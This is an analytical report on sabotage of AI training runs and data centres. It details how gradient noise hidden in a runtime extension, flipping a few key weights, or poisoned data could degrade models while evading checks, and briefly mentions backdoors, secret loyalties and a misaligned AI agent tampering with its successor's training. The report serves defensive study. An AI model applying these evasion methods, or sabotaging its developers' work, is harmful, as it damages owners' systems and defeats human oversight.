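# Sabotage of AI systems and their computing infrastructure

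## What sabotage of AI systems is, and how it differs from theft

Sabotage of an AI system is a deliberate hostile act that damages the system, or something it runs on, so that the system malfunctions or stops working. A saboteur might alter the data a model learns from, tamper with the chips or code that train it, or cut the power to the building that houses it. A thief instead copies something valuable out of the owner's control, and the original keeps working. The best-known work on protecting advanced AI concerns theft, and that focus still affects what developers measure and defend against.

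Information security has three customary aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. US federal law defines all three in *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, published by govinfo. Confidentiality means preserving authorised limits on who may see information. Integrity means guarding it against improper modification or destruction. Availability means ensuring timely and reliable access to it. The law places destruction under integrity, though wiping a disk also makes its data unavailable.

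*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI models, applies the three aims to AI. Its typical threat to confidentiality is someone stealing a model. Its typical threat to integrity is someone planting hidden behaviour in a model, and to availability, someone flooding a data centre with requests until service fails. Theft, also called exfiltration, attacks confidentiality, while sabotage attacks the integrity or availability of an AI system or the infrastructure it runs on. Sabotage requires intent to harm, but the motive doesn't matter, so a foreign intelligence service and an aggrieved employee can both commit it.

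### The parts of an AI data centre

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A training run takes weeks or months of computation on a very large body of data. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is useful for locating where all this happens. It starts from the layout of scientific supercomputers and divides the computing environment into four zones.

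The computing zone holds the accelerators, chips such as GPUs and TPUs designed for the arithmetic of training and inference. Fast networks connect thousands of them into a cluster that works as one machine. During training, the accelerators constantly exchange corrections to the weights, so each depends on the others. Guo and Tomlinson warn that one failed node can halt a run of several weeks.

The data storage zone holds the training data, finished weights and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run's state. If something goes wrong, engineers can roll back to an earlier checkpoint, discarding the work done since.

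The access zone connects the data centre to the outside. It checks who users are, and its gateway passes their requests to the models. Separate machines in this zone move large datasets in and out. Administrators use the management zone to configure the other machines, schedule jobs, and watch logs for signs of trouble.

A thief who wants the weights must reach a place that holds them, usually storage or the memory of the accelerators, and then get them out. A saboteur has more options, such as corrupting training data, disabling a network in the computing zone, blocking a gateway or, as a malicious administrator, issuing a harmful command. Each of these would do damage without requiring the saboteur to read the weights.

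The target also extends beyond the four zones. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain, the staff and the operational technology (the control systems that run power and cooling) to a separate NIST effort, but they note that an attack on power or cooling can deny service just as an attack on the computers can.

### What a thief needs and what a saboteur needs

| | Theft | Sabotage |
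|---|---|---|
| What must the attacker achieve? | Reach the asset, read it and get a usable copy out | Alter, damage or halt something the system depends on |
| Must anything leave the building? | Yes. Weights can run to terabytes, though a research secret may fit in one conversation | No. A short command going in may be enough, and a cut power line needs no data at all |
| What does the victim notice? | Often nothing, because the original still works | Anything from an immediate outage to a slow decline that resembles ordinary faults |
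| Can the victim undo the damage? | No. The owner cannot recall the copies | Often, if a clean copy exists and the victim knows when the tampering began. The lost time is gone |
| Who gains? | The thief, who now has a working asset | Anyone who benefits from the victim's delay or failure, including rivals who took no part |

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a finished model cost less than half a US cent. A saboteur saves no money and gains only relative to the victim, so sabotage is worthwhile only to someone who cares about the victim's position. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list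 of leading threats to integrity because stealing weights or ordinary extortion pays better.

Reversibility is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Developers routinely record a model's error on test data at each checkpoint, so if an attacker added random noise to the weights, the sudden jump in error would stand out, as Banerjee and Aarne note, and the developer could go back to a clean copy. But rollback works only if someone can date the tampering. In a fictional scenario that opens their report, a company finds out after nine months that its coding model has been writing exploitable flaws into customers' software. By then nobody can tell which of the systems updated in that time are safe, and restoring a clean copy of the model would not repair them.

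The row about what leaves the building matters most for defence, because much anti-theft design relies on it. RAND reasoned that the size of frontier weights makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent, and it recommended hardware that caps how fast data can leave. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the gateway lets out at most 20 gigabytes a day, a thief needs at least 100 days to copy them, using the full allowance every day without being detected.

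The same gateway does almost nothing against sabotage. An instruction to delete every checkpoint fits on one line, travels inwards, and produces no unusual outgoing traffic. Guo and Tomlinson mention limits on incoming data as well, but volume is the wrong thing to measure there too. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A few hundred documents among the terabytes of a training set would not trip any sensible limit. (RAND's experts did not agree that output caps work well even against theft. Some thought them extremely useful, others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use.)

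Anti-theft security still helps against sabotage. RAND's catalogue of ways to reach the weights includes phishing, bribery, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers, all of which a saboteur could also use. Several of RAND's examples are cases of disruption, including the WannaCry ransomware, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and the NotPetya attack, which wiped data at a total cost estimated above $10 billion. Controls that keep intruders out, or that require two people to approve a sensitive action, help against both thieves and saboteurs. Controls that act only on the final step of a theft, when the thief moves the copy out, do not stop sabotage.

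### Degrading a model and turning it

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into model sabotage and model subversion. In model sabotage, the attacker makes the model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation, or more expensive to run. In model subversion, the attacker plants behaviour that makes the model serve the attacker's interests, much like a sleeper agent.

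They grade subversion by sophistication. A model might lean towards one government's political line, which testers can discover by asking it enough sensitive questions. It might contain a backdoor. Or it might have what they call a secret loyalty, and scheme for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. They judged that secret loyalties were beyond the models of the time but possible in the near future.

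They argue that model sabotage is relatively easy to detect because performance monitoring and capability tests will reveal the drop in performance. That seems right for a deployed model that suddenly gets worse. It is less certain for a model still in training, because nobody knows exactly how capable a new, larger model should be, and a modest shortfall could be mistaken for the result of a poor design.

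Subversion is a border case. It counts as sabotage under the definition above because someone has breached the model's integrity by altering it without the owner's consent, but in most other respects it resembles espionage. The model stays available and may score as well as before on tests. The owner keeps deploying it, and the attacker gains a working tool, which is closer to what a thief gains than what a saboteur does. A defender who checks only for lost capability would not detect the subversion.

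The term "model sabotage" also covers less than sabotage of AI in general. To limit their scope, Banerjee and Aarne exclude attacks that introduce bugs or inefficiencies into training infrastructure to slow a developer down. They call such attacks "quite plausible", particularly in an intense AI arms race between the United States and China.

### Other hard cases

Extortionists use ransomware to lock an owner's data and then demand money for the key. They may have no interest in AI and no wish for the damage to last, but the attack is sabotage because it deliberately makes the data unavailable. Many ransomware gangs also copy the data first and threaten to publish it. This is theft as well as sabotage, and restoring from backup recovers the data but does not undo the theft.

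Sabotage is intentional, so accidental failures do not count, however much damage they do. For example, Guo and Tomlinson describe data centres where hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, as well as silent data corruption, in which a defective chip that passed factory testing returns a wrong answer without raising an error. Defenders usually learn whether a failure was intentional only well after the run has stalled or the results have gone wrong.

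A supplier cutting off chips is harder to classify. US law offers a partial test. In the text on govinfo, an event that jeopardises one of the three aims is a security "incident" if it happens "without lawful authority". A manufacturer that stops selling because of an export ban or an expired contract is lawfully withholding future goods. The customer may lose more time than it would to any hacker, but this is a supply problem. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes supply remedies, such as mapping the components that come from a single source and building strategic reserves of critical ones. If the manufacturer instead used a hidden function to disable chips it had already delivered, that would be sabotage. An intermediate case is a government ordering a domestic company to disable chips abroad. The order may be lawful in the country that gives it and a hostile act in the country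 where the chips stop working. The statutory test cannot settle which country's law counts, so a defender would be wise to plan for such an order as sabotage.

Theft can also be a step toward sabotage. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, Chinese operatives steal engineers' credentials, use the access to work out how the company filters its training data, and then fill public code repositories with poisoned material that they know will pass the filters. The stolen knowledge has little value in itself, but without it they could only guess which poisoned data would survive. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a corrupted model separately and replaces the real one with it. A stolen copy of the original would presumably be the best starting point for a convincing replacement. In both cases, the theft violates confidentiality and the sabotage violates integrity,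 and preventing the theft would have made the sabotage harder.

Researchers in AI safety also use "sabotage" to describe an AI model undermining the work of its own developers, for example by deliberately doing a research task badly. This is a different subject with its own literature, because the model is the suspected saboteur rather than the target. Banerjee and Aarne touch on it when they list misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers and imagine one tampering with the training of its successor.

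### RAND's report and the five security levels

Much of the field's vocabulary, and much of its emphasis on theft, comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to get at model weights and estimated, on a scale of one to five, how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. It then defined five security levels, one for each class of attacker, and generally assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it counters. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

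| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level groups | Hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers of security |
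| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation for stored weights, eight independent layers |

RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024 and expected that achieving it would probably take help from the national security community.

RAND's report focused "exclusively" on the theft, copying or mimicry of the weights of frontier models. RAND acknowledged that protecting a model's integrity and availability also matters, but left both to others. It omitted data poisoning, the planting of harmful material in training data, because it considered poisoning unlikely to form part of a weight theft. It chose weights because they concentrate the whole investment in a model and because it thought them more practical to secure than, say, a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize. RAND left out sabotage to limit the report's scope, not because it found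 sabotage unlikely, and its conclusion calls for further work on preventing theft and on protecting integrity and availability.

Readers can easily forget that qualification when a level becomes shorthand for "secure". RAND defined the levels broadly, by the attackers that a system can withstand, but it chose the measures for each level with theft in mind. Some of them also help against sabotage. SL3, for instance, includes frequent comparison of machines against a known good configuration, which ought to catch some tampering. At least one measure could help an attacker who only wants to stop production. SL5 puts security ahead of availability, to the point of forbidding engineers to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical production fault. That tradeoff is reasonable for keeping weights secret, but it could make an outage last longer.

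RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), is still concerned with theft and leakage. It extends the scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, and renames the 2024 levels "weight SLs" to distinguish them from the new ones. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

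Banerjee and Aarne explain the imbalance partly by incentives. Companies lose revenue and customers during outages, so they argue that the market already provides for availability but underinvests in integrity. This is more convincing for inference than for training. A company that sells access to a model loses money in the first hour of an outage, so it buys protection. But ordinary commercial reliability measures defend against breakdowns and common attackers, and there is no obvious reason why they should also protect against a state that wants to delay a training run. Nevo, lead author of the 2024 report, similarly argues that companies underinvest in preventing hidden tampering, because backdoors that a foreign adversary plants for use in wartime do not reduce peacetime profits.

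Nevo's essay also widens the goal of SL5 to protection from "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage". Nevo calls for interfaces that stop any one person from copying or altering the weights. But the essay's table of attack methods is still the one RAND drew up in 2024 for the theft of weights.

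## How an AI cluster fails differently from ordinary IT

The familiar attacks that disrupt ordinary IT are ransomware, wipers (which erase files without demanding a ransom) and denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system with requests). Victims usually notice quickly, because staff cannot open their files or customers cannot load the website. The recovery is also well practised, and involves disconnecting the affected machines, reinstalling clean software and restoring the data from backup.

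An AI data centre contains plenty of ordinary IT, and attacks that work on such systems elsewhere would work there too. Training runs depend on these routine services, as accidents have shown. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that crashed because the credentials identifying the job to other systems expired partway through. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted 2,755 incidents of insufficient disk space and 1,104 errors in one storage system over three months of training jobs at the Chinese technology company. An intruder with administrator access could cause the same faults deliberately. Ransomware or data-wiping malware would probably do the most harm in the storage zone, because a run that loses all its checkpoints has to start over.

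Floods of traffic affect some AI workloads more than others. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could craft inputs that take unusual amounts of computation to answer, or use floods to stop live data from reaching a model that trains on it continuously. But a training run that uses stored data doesn't answer public requests, so a flood at the gateway would mostly hurt inference.

The computing zone is less like ordinary IT. It most resembles a scientific supercomputer, on which thousands of processors work on one simulation and save their progress in case something breaks. Guo and Tomlinson therefore borrow existing security guidance for supercomputers, then list the differences. AI data centres pack in more accelerators, use less precise arithmetic, and have networks designed for constant exchange between chips. They also serve far more outside users and take in far more outside data,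 which exposes the access zone. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model, reports that a job on 16,000 GPUs had more complex ways to fail than much larger clusters of conventional processors that the company had run.

### One job on thousands of chips

A large website runs on many independent servers. If one of a thousand fails, the others take over its visitors and the site loses a thousandth of its capacity. Most large training runs, by contrast, are synchronous, meaning that all the accelerators complete each step together.

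Engineers typically divide the accelerators into replicas, each of which holds a complete copy of the model spread over many chips. In every step, each replica processes its own batch of data and computes a gradient (a list of small corrections, one for each weight). The replicas add up their gradients over the network, and each applies the total to its copy of the weights before the next step begins. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a step at Meta takes about 20 seconds on average.

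If one chip stops, the gradient sum never completes and the other chips wait. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that one slow chip can hold back thousands of others. If a chip instead sends a wrong number, the others carry on, the error enters the total, and every replica applies it. Wan and colleagues point out that the combined gradient no longer shows which machine contributed the bad value.

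Restarting takes longer as clusters grow. After a failure in a synchronous job, the system has to find a replacement machine, reconnect all the others, load the last checkpoint and run a slow first step. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting alone took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. They estimated that at 100,000 GPUs, failures would occur every 18 minutes and recovery would take up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training.

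Their remedy is to restart only the replica that failed while the others keep training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%. It should reduce the disruption from deliberate halts as well as accidental ones, provided the attacker can reach only one replica. It does much less against corruption, because the replicas still add their gradients together, so a plausible wrong value in one reaches all of them.

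### Failures every few hours

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* contains the best-known public record of how often a large training run is interrupted. Over 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance and configuration changes, and the other 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, including faulty GPUs (148) and GPU memory (72).

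Those figures are now two years old. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a recurring job of about 32,000 GPUs. The earlier rate, from the Llama 3 cluster with its eight GPUs per server, was about 3.8. Assuming the newer job also had eight GPUs per server, individual servers seem to have become more reliable, but the job still broke about every 2.6 hours because it used twice as many servers. The 18-minute figure for 100,000 GPUs must have a different basis, because scaling up the 2.3 rate gives a failure roughly every 50 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between accelerators, cites an estimate that even if each network link failed only once in five years, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first job failure within half an hour.

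A deliberate fault could go unnoticed among this many accidents. Salpekar and colleagues sort 678 interruptions into categories such as memory, cables, software bugs and host maintenance, with no category for deliberate acts. There is no reason to suspect that any of the 678 was deliberate, but an operator would probably file a deliberate act under the fault it most resembled. Sixty-one of the entries are "watchdog timeouts", a label that describes the symptom (a communication that never finished) but not the cause.

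The same symptom can have different causes even when nobody means harm. In one month of large jobs at ByteDance, Wan and colleagues traced 26 hangs, 21 to infrastructure and five to the engineers' own code. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, 21 came from infrastructure and 41 from code. A hung job may also write nothing to its logs until a timer expires after 30 or 60 minutes. *Mycroft* (2025), which describes a tool for tracing such faults, calls them "gray failures" when training halts without an obvious alert. Slowdowns caused by network congestion last even longer, 72 minutes on average, according to measurements that *MCCL* cites.

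Operators have good reasons not to investigate every failure. An idle cluster is very expensive, so the ByteDance system quickly removes suspect machines, sometimes including healthy ones, and leaves the exact cause for later. Across 19 large jobs, retrying resolved 23% of failures. The Llama 3 run needed significant manual intervention only three times, and automation handled the rest. As a result, most interruptions end before anyone asks whether a person caused them. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from an American think tank, observes that the cost of lost computing time also complicates decisions about containing an attack.

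A saboteur could hide small attacks among a cluster's routine failures, but would gain little from them. Suppose someone had added one halt a day to the Llama 3 training run. The run already averaged almost eight unexpected interruptions a day, and if these occurred independently, anything from five to eleven would be unremarkable, so one more on a given day would not stand out. Over 54 days, the extra halts would increase interruptions by 13%. A statistician could probably detect that against a stable baseline, but failure rates can change for innocent reasons. Salpekar and colleagues found that one class of component caused negligible trouble in an earlier version of a job but 18% of interruptions in a later one, partly because of a firmware bug in storage drives. If each added halt delayed the Llama 3 run by 20 minutes, the saboteur would have slowed it by only 1.4%. A larger attack that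 hit several machines at once would be easier to spot, because Wan and colleagues report that accidental failures usually affect single machines and very rarely several together.

High failure rates therefore seem to give a saboteur better cover for corrupting results than for causing halts. Operators who can recover from a halt in minutes lose little to an extra one, but they can dismiss a machine that silently returns wrong results as another faulty chip. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites an estimate that accidental silent data corruption occurred about once every week or two during the training of Google's Gemini.

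### No clean copy to compare with

When administrators suspect that someone has altered an ordinary program, they can compare it with a trusted copy or rebuild it from its source code. For a model, they can use a checksum, a short number computed from a file, to detect any change to the weights since the developer recorded the checksum. But a checksum cannot show whether the training that produced the weights was sound. Because the weights come from training, there is no source code to check them against, and the only full reference would be a second training run on trusted machines, which would cost as much as the first.

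Sabotage of a training run can be hard to recognise when the damage is slight. *(A)iSpy* (2026), a paper on malicious code hidden in training software, describes an attack meant to leave a model 1 to 3 percentage points below what it would otherwise achieve. Results vary by about that much between untampered training runs, so the owner could easily blame poor settings or bad luck.

To find faulty chips, engineers have developed comparisons that need less computation. Wan and colleagues give every machine the same small model and the same input, run a single training step, and remove any machine whose answer differs by even one bit. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues repeat a short stretch of training on single servers with all sources of randomness switched off and look for checkpoints that do not match. Both tests should catch a machine that makes an error during the test, but they would miss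 tampering that is identical everywhere, such as a poisoned dataset or an altered training program installed on every server, because all the machines would then produce the same result.

The training program's source code keeps changing. ByteDance's engineers stopped jobs 9,582 times in three months to change code or data, about 17% of all recorded incidents, and one job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days. Wan and colleagues note that when a fault appears just after an update, it is hard to tell whether the new code or the hardware caused it. To rule out sabotage, a defender would have to record which code, data and machines were used in each stretch of training. Guo and Tomlinson ask for similar custody records for data, running from its first collection to its influence on the weights, and acknowledge that it is difficult to produce them without slowing the cluster.

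### Networks with few places to look

Companies usually inspect traffic where it enters or leaves a network, using firewalls and similar devices. Most traffic in a training cluster never leaves the cluster. FAI argues that this makes perimeter defences less useful, and that accelerator networks lack places to inspect traffic or enforce rules.

Traffic inside an AI cluster is hard to inspect, partly because there is so much of it. The links between GPUs in the Llama 3 cluster ran at 400 gigabits per second. If all 16,384 GPUs fully used a link of that speed, the total would exceed 6 million gigabits per second. A device that paused to examine each message would also slow the steps that every chip is waiting for. In addition, these networks use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write directly into another's memory. The data bypasses the receiving machine's operating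 system, where a conventional security program would look for it.

Even a perfect view of the traffic might not help much in detecting sabotage. A firewall can recognise a forbidden address or known malware, but a gradient is a long list of numbers that nobody can predict without repeating the calculation, so a slightly wrong one looks like a correct one.

Operators get better information from the communication software. Salpekar and colleagues collect records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds, showing which chips joined each exchange and which are holding it up. They tested the tool by injecting about 1,500 failures that made jobs hang, and it identified the responsible server in 97.8% of cases. This is strong evidence that an operator can quickly find where a job has stalled. The tool tracks only the timing and progress of messages, so the test doesn't show whether it can detect corrupted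 values. The records are also stored in the memory of the servers they describe, so an intruder who controlled a server might be able to falsify them.

### Arithmetic that tolerates errors

Scientific simulations traditionally store numbers in 32 or 64 bits. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI accelerators have moved to 16 bits and increasingly to 8, which makes training faster and uses less memory and power. Using fewer bits also makes rounding coarser. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, and the chip must round anything between them to one or the other. Rounding also makes the order of addition matter, so the same job spread differently over a cluster can give slightly different results. Engineers limit these errors by doing sensitive sums at higher precision, as Meta did when adding up gradients for Llama 3.

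Training works anyway, because each step makes only a small correction and later steps can compensate for errors in earlier ones. This tolerance helps defenders, since most random errors do no lasting harm and an attacker who wants a measurable effect has to do more than flip an occasional digit. It also makes sabotage harder to detect, because small discrepancies are no longer suspicious in themselves. Physicists can often check a simulation against a law of nature, such as conservation of energy, but training has no comparable check on each step.

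Operators therefore watch for large changes. The ByteDance system treats a fivefold jump in the training error or gradient size, or a result that is not a valid number, as a sign of a fault. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million, and engineers used their position in the model to trace the faulty server. A threshold like ByteDance's will catch accidents of that kind, but a small, persistent bias could stay below it for a long time. The damage from that delay depends on how the cluster saves its work.

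### What late detection costs

Saving a checkpoint takes time, but so does repeating work after a failure, and the best interval between checkpoints balances the two. The standard formula is the Young-Daly rule, after J. W. Young, who published it in 1974, and J. T. Daly, who refined it in 2006. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. Let F be the mean time between failures, S the time that saving holds up the job, T the interval between checkpoints and R the time to restart. Then the time lost for each failure is

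lost time = (F / T) × S + T / 2 + R

The first term is the number of checkpoints between failures multiplied by the cost of each. The T / 2 appears because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. R does not depend on T. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives

T = √(2 × S × F)

The Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or 1,296 hours, so F is about 3.1 hours, or 186 minutes. If each checkpoint holds up the job for one minute, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. The example uses a restart time of 10 minutes, in line with the recovery times reported from Meta and ByteDance. The table compares an attack that openly halts the run with one that corrupts it, where the operator discovers the corruption after five days and rolls back to a clean checkpoint. The one-minute pause, the five-day delay and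 the price of $2 per GPU-hour are illustrative.

| | Open halt | Corruption found after five days |
|---|---|---|
| Work discarded | About 10 minutes | About 120 hours |
| Restart | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Loss on 16,384 GPUs | About 5,400 GPU-hours | About 2 million GPU-hours |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | About $11,000 | About $4 million |

The corruption wastes roughly 360 times as much computing as the halt, almost entirely because it takes longer to find. An attacker would have to cause about 360 halts to waste as much, nearly as many as the whole Llama 3 training run had by accident.

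Faster checkpointing widens the gap between the work lost to a halt and the work lost to corruption. Many systems now save in the background, pausing the job for seconds or less, and Wan and colleagues report saving at every step with less than 0.9% overhead. A halted job then loses almost no work, but the corrupted run still loses five days.

Should an operator who fears late detection save less often? Saxena and colleagues conclude that when an error takes longer to detect than the usual interval, the best interval becomes slightly longer than the delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) reaches a different answer, that Young's formula remains a good approximation however long detection takes. The 2013 result looks more useful here. A delay of five days destroys five days of work whatever the interval, so it adds a constant to the loss and leaves the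 optimum where it was. Saxena and colleagues round the delay down to a whole number of intervals, which makes it disappear from their formula whenever the interval is longer. Followed literally, their advice would mean saving every five days on a cluster that fails every three hours, and the run would hardly ever reach its next checkpoint. (They intend it for particular classes of error.)

Operators should keep more than one checkpoint. They need to save as often as the failure rate requires and keep checkpoints for as long as a problem might go undetected. Saving every 19 minutes for five days produces more than 370 checkpoints, each of which can run to terabytes. Keeping one a day would cost far less and add at most a day to the training lost. Each extra checkpoint also gives a thief another chance to steal the model, since a checkpoint is, as FAI notes, both the means of recovery and a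 portable copy of the model.

The example probably overstates ordinary losses. With these inputs the cluster would lose about 16% of its time to saving, repeated work and restarts, whereas Meta reported more than 90% effective training time. Correcting this would further reduce the estimated loss from the halt. The 10-minute restart, however, could be too short for some systems. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes one restart in which loading the checkpoint took only 11.8% of the time between the failure and the next completed step, so an operator who allows only for loading time will underestimate the outage.

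The five-day delay is the most important assumption and has the least evidence behind it. The closest published figures are for accidental faults at Meta, where 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption came from just seven servers, and finding the causes took from several hours to several days. Those errors had produced visible symptoms before the investigations began, and nobody was trying to hide them. Deliberate corruption might take much longer to find, or a routine evaluation might expose it the same day.

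The calculation also treats all work after the tampering as worthless, but if the damage is mild, an owner might keep the run and accept a slightly worse model. The operator also may not know when the tampering began. With a reliable test for corrupted checkpoints, the operator could find the last clean one among 370 in nine tests by repeated halving, but such a test may not exist for subtle tampering. An open attack can waste more computing time than a hidden one if it also destroys the checkpoints. A halt on day 54 that left nothing to restore would waste about 21 million GPU-hours, even if the operator noticed it at once.

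## Tampering with a training run

An engineer on a large training run can usually edit the training code, start and stop jobs, and overwrite checkpoints. An intruder who takes over that engineer's account can do the same. Either could end the run by deleting its checkpoints or adding a bug that makes it crash. They could also let the run finish but make it produce a weaker model.

Engineers notice a crash quickly and work on it until training resumes. If it recurs after they replace the hardware, they check the code, where the change history shows who edited what. A model that performs poorly does not prompt the same search, because its developers can blame their own design choices. They also see the result only after they have paid for the whole run.

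### Noise that starts late

*(A)iSpy* describes and tests an attack that weakens a model in this way. In the paper's main scenario, the attacker publishes a package advertised as a way to speed up training, and a developer installs it. The package registers as an extension to the runtime, the software layer that carries out the model's calculations on the chips. Runtimes accept outside extensions because each make of chip needs its own. Extensions work directly on the numbers in memory, because copying them first would slow training, and they need only an ordinary user's permissions. ONNX Runtime, an open-source runtime from Microsoft, gives extensions more access than other runtimes do. An extension to it can alter a gradient after the chips have computed it and before the training program applies it to the weights.

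A trusted engineer who only wants to weaken the model could do it by adding one line to the training code, without seeing the training data, the model's design or its test scores.

The added code puts random noise into the gradients late in training. It does nothing early on, when gradients are large and later steps would repair the damage. As the model converges (approaches its best performance), the gradients shrink. The code starts adding noise once they have fallen well below their peak, and adds more as they fall further. By then the real corrections are too small to undo the random ones, so the model levels off slightly below where it should. The aim is to reduce accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points.

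The researchers tested the attack on three image-recognition models and three standard image datasets. They ran each of the nine combinations three times. The table gives the average accuracy without the attack and the points lost with it.

| Picture collection | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7%, lost 0.1 | 94.4%, lost 0.3 | 91.8%, lost 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.8%, lost 1.8 | 78.1%, lost 2.3 | 70.8%, lost 2.9 |
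| ImageNet | 65.8%, lost 0.8 | 69.6%, lost 0.5 | 67.2%, lost 1.5 |

The average loss was 1.4 points. Only five of the nine models were in the intended range, and the smallest loss, 0.1 points, would hardly justify a saboteur's risk of being caught.

*(A)iSpy*'s own measurements cast doubt on its argument that an owner would mistake the drop in performance for ordinary variation between runs. Clean runs that differed only in their random starting point had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.5 points. Wherever the noise lowered performance by more than a point, the drop was at least three times the standard deviation for that model. An owner who trained the same model several times, with and without the suspect code, would see the difference. Frontier developers cannot afford to do that with their largest models, so the attack would go unnoticed mainly because they have no clean run to compare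 with.

The noise may also be distinguishable from normal fluctuation, contrary to the paper's description. The formula scales the noise to the natural spread of values in the gradient, and in eight of the nine set-ups the published settings make it at least ten times that spread from the start. If the experiments followed the formula, the overall size of the gradient would have jumped about tenfold or more. ByteDance's monitoring system treats a fivefold jump as a fault. An operator who measured gradients after the noise was added would probably catch it at once, but one who measured them before that point, or relied on figures from the compromised runtime, would see nothing odd.

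None of the nine models was a language model, and the attack might work differently on one. The image models were trained on the same pictures 30 to 200 times, until they had little left to learn. Language models are usually trained on most of their data once or a few times, so their gradients may not shrink in the same way. Developers also tend to train language models with an update rule that scales each weight's correction by the size of its recent gradients, which would change the effect of added noise.

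The paper's results do not settle whether deeper models resist better, as it suggests. ResNet-50, the deeper of the two ResNets, lost less than ResNet-18 only on ImageNet, where the researchers gave it half of ResNet-18's noise setting. On both CIFAR collections, they gave it twice ResNet-18's setting, and it lost more. These tests also don't show what the same method would do to a frontier model.

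### Corrupting a few weights

*(A)iSpy* also includes a denial-of-service variant, which aims to make the model useless. Near the end of training, the code uses the gradients passing through the runtime to identify the 25 most important weights, and saves them in a 200-byte list. When the owner later uses the model, the code reverses the sign of each weight on the list, which takes about a millisecond.

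Across ten combinations of image model and dataset, accuracy fell by 29.5 to 88.5 percentage points. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 89% to 0.5%, where guessing would score 0.1%. Two language models, BERT and a version of Meta's LLaMA, had been more than 93% accurate at judging whether a short text was positive or negative. Both fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

Damage this severe would show up the first time anyone tested the model. The researchers altered only a few weights, partly to evade integrity checks, but that helps only against checks that look for large changes. A checksum of the saved file would catch even one altered bit, but it would miss a change made in memory after the model had loaded. Reloading a clean file with clean software would undo such a change.

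The researchers also tested whether existing security tools would detect their malicious software. Five malware scanners did not flag it. The researchers treat this as a gap in the scanners' rules, because none of the public rule sets they surveyed covers this type of program. A tool that displays the structure of a finished model showed nothing unusual in a backdoored one, because the extra operations had run only during training. A detector that used the timing and internal activity of each layer did no better than chance. None of these tools monitored gradient size.

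### What the logged loss can reveal

Developers log the loss, a measure of the model's error, throughout training. Banerjee and Aarne argue that noise added to the weights would stand out in this log. They therefore consider direct changes to the weights a lesser threat than poisoned data, though they cite no experiment.

The argument is convincing for a single edit to a saved checkpoint. Anyone can load the checkpoint, measure its loss again and compare the result with the value recorded when the training program saved it. An edit small enough to escape notice also does little harm, particularly in the middle of a run, when later training will correct much of it. The tests with 25 altered weights are consistent with this, since even a tiny edit had an obvious effect when it was chosen to do damage.

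Noise in the gradients leaves no such mismatch between checkpoint and log, because the training program logs the loss of the same weights it computed from the tampered gradients. Signing the checkpoints would not help either, since the training program did produce them and the signatures would be valid. *(A)iSpy* reports a gradual drift over the last 13 to 47% of training, with no sudden collapse. Banerjee and Aarne's claim therefore holds for edits to stored weights but not for tampering with the process that produces them.

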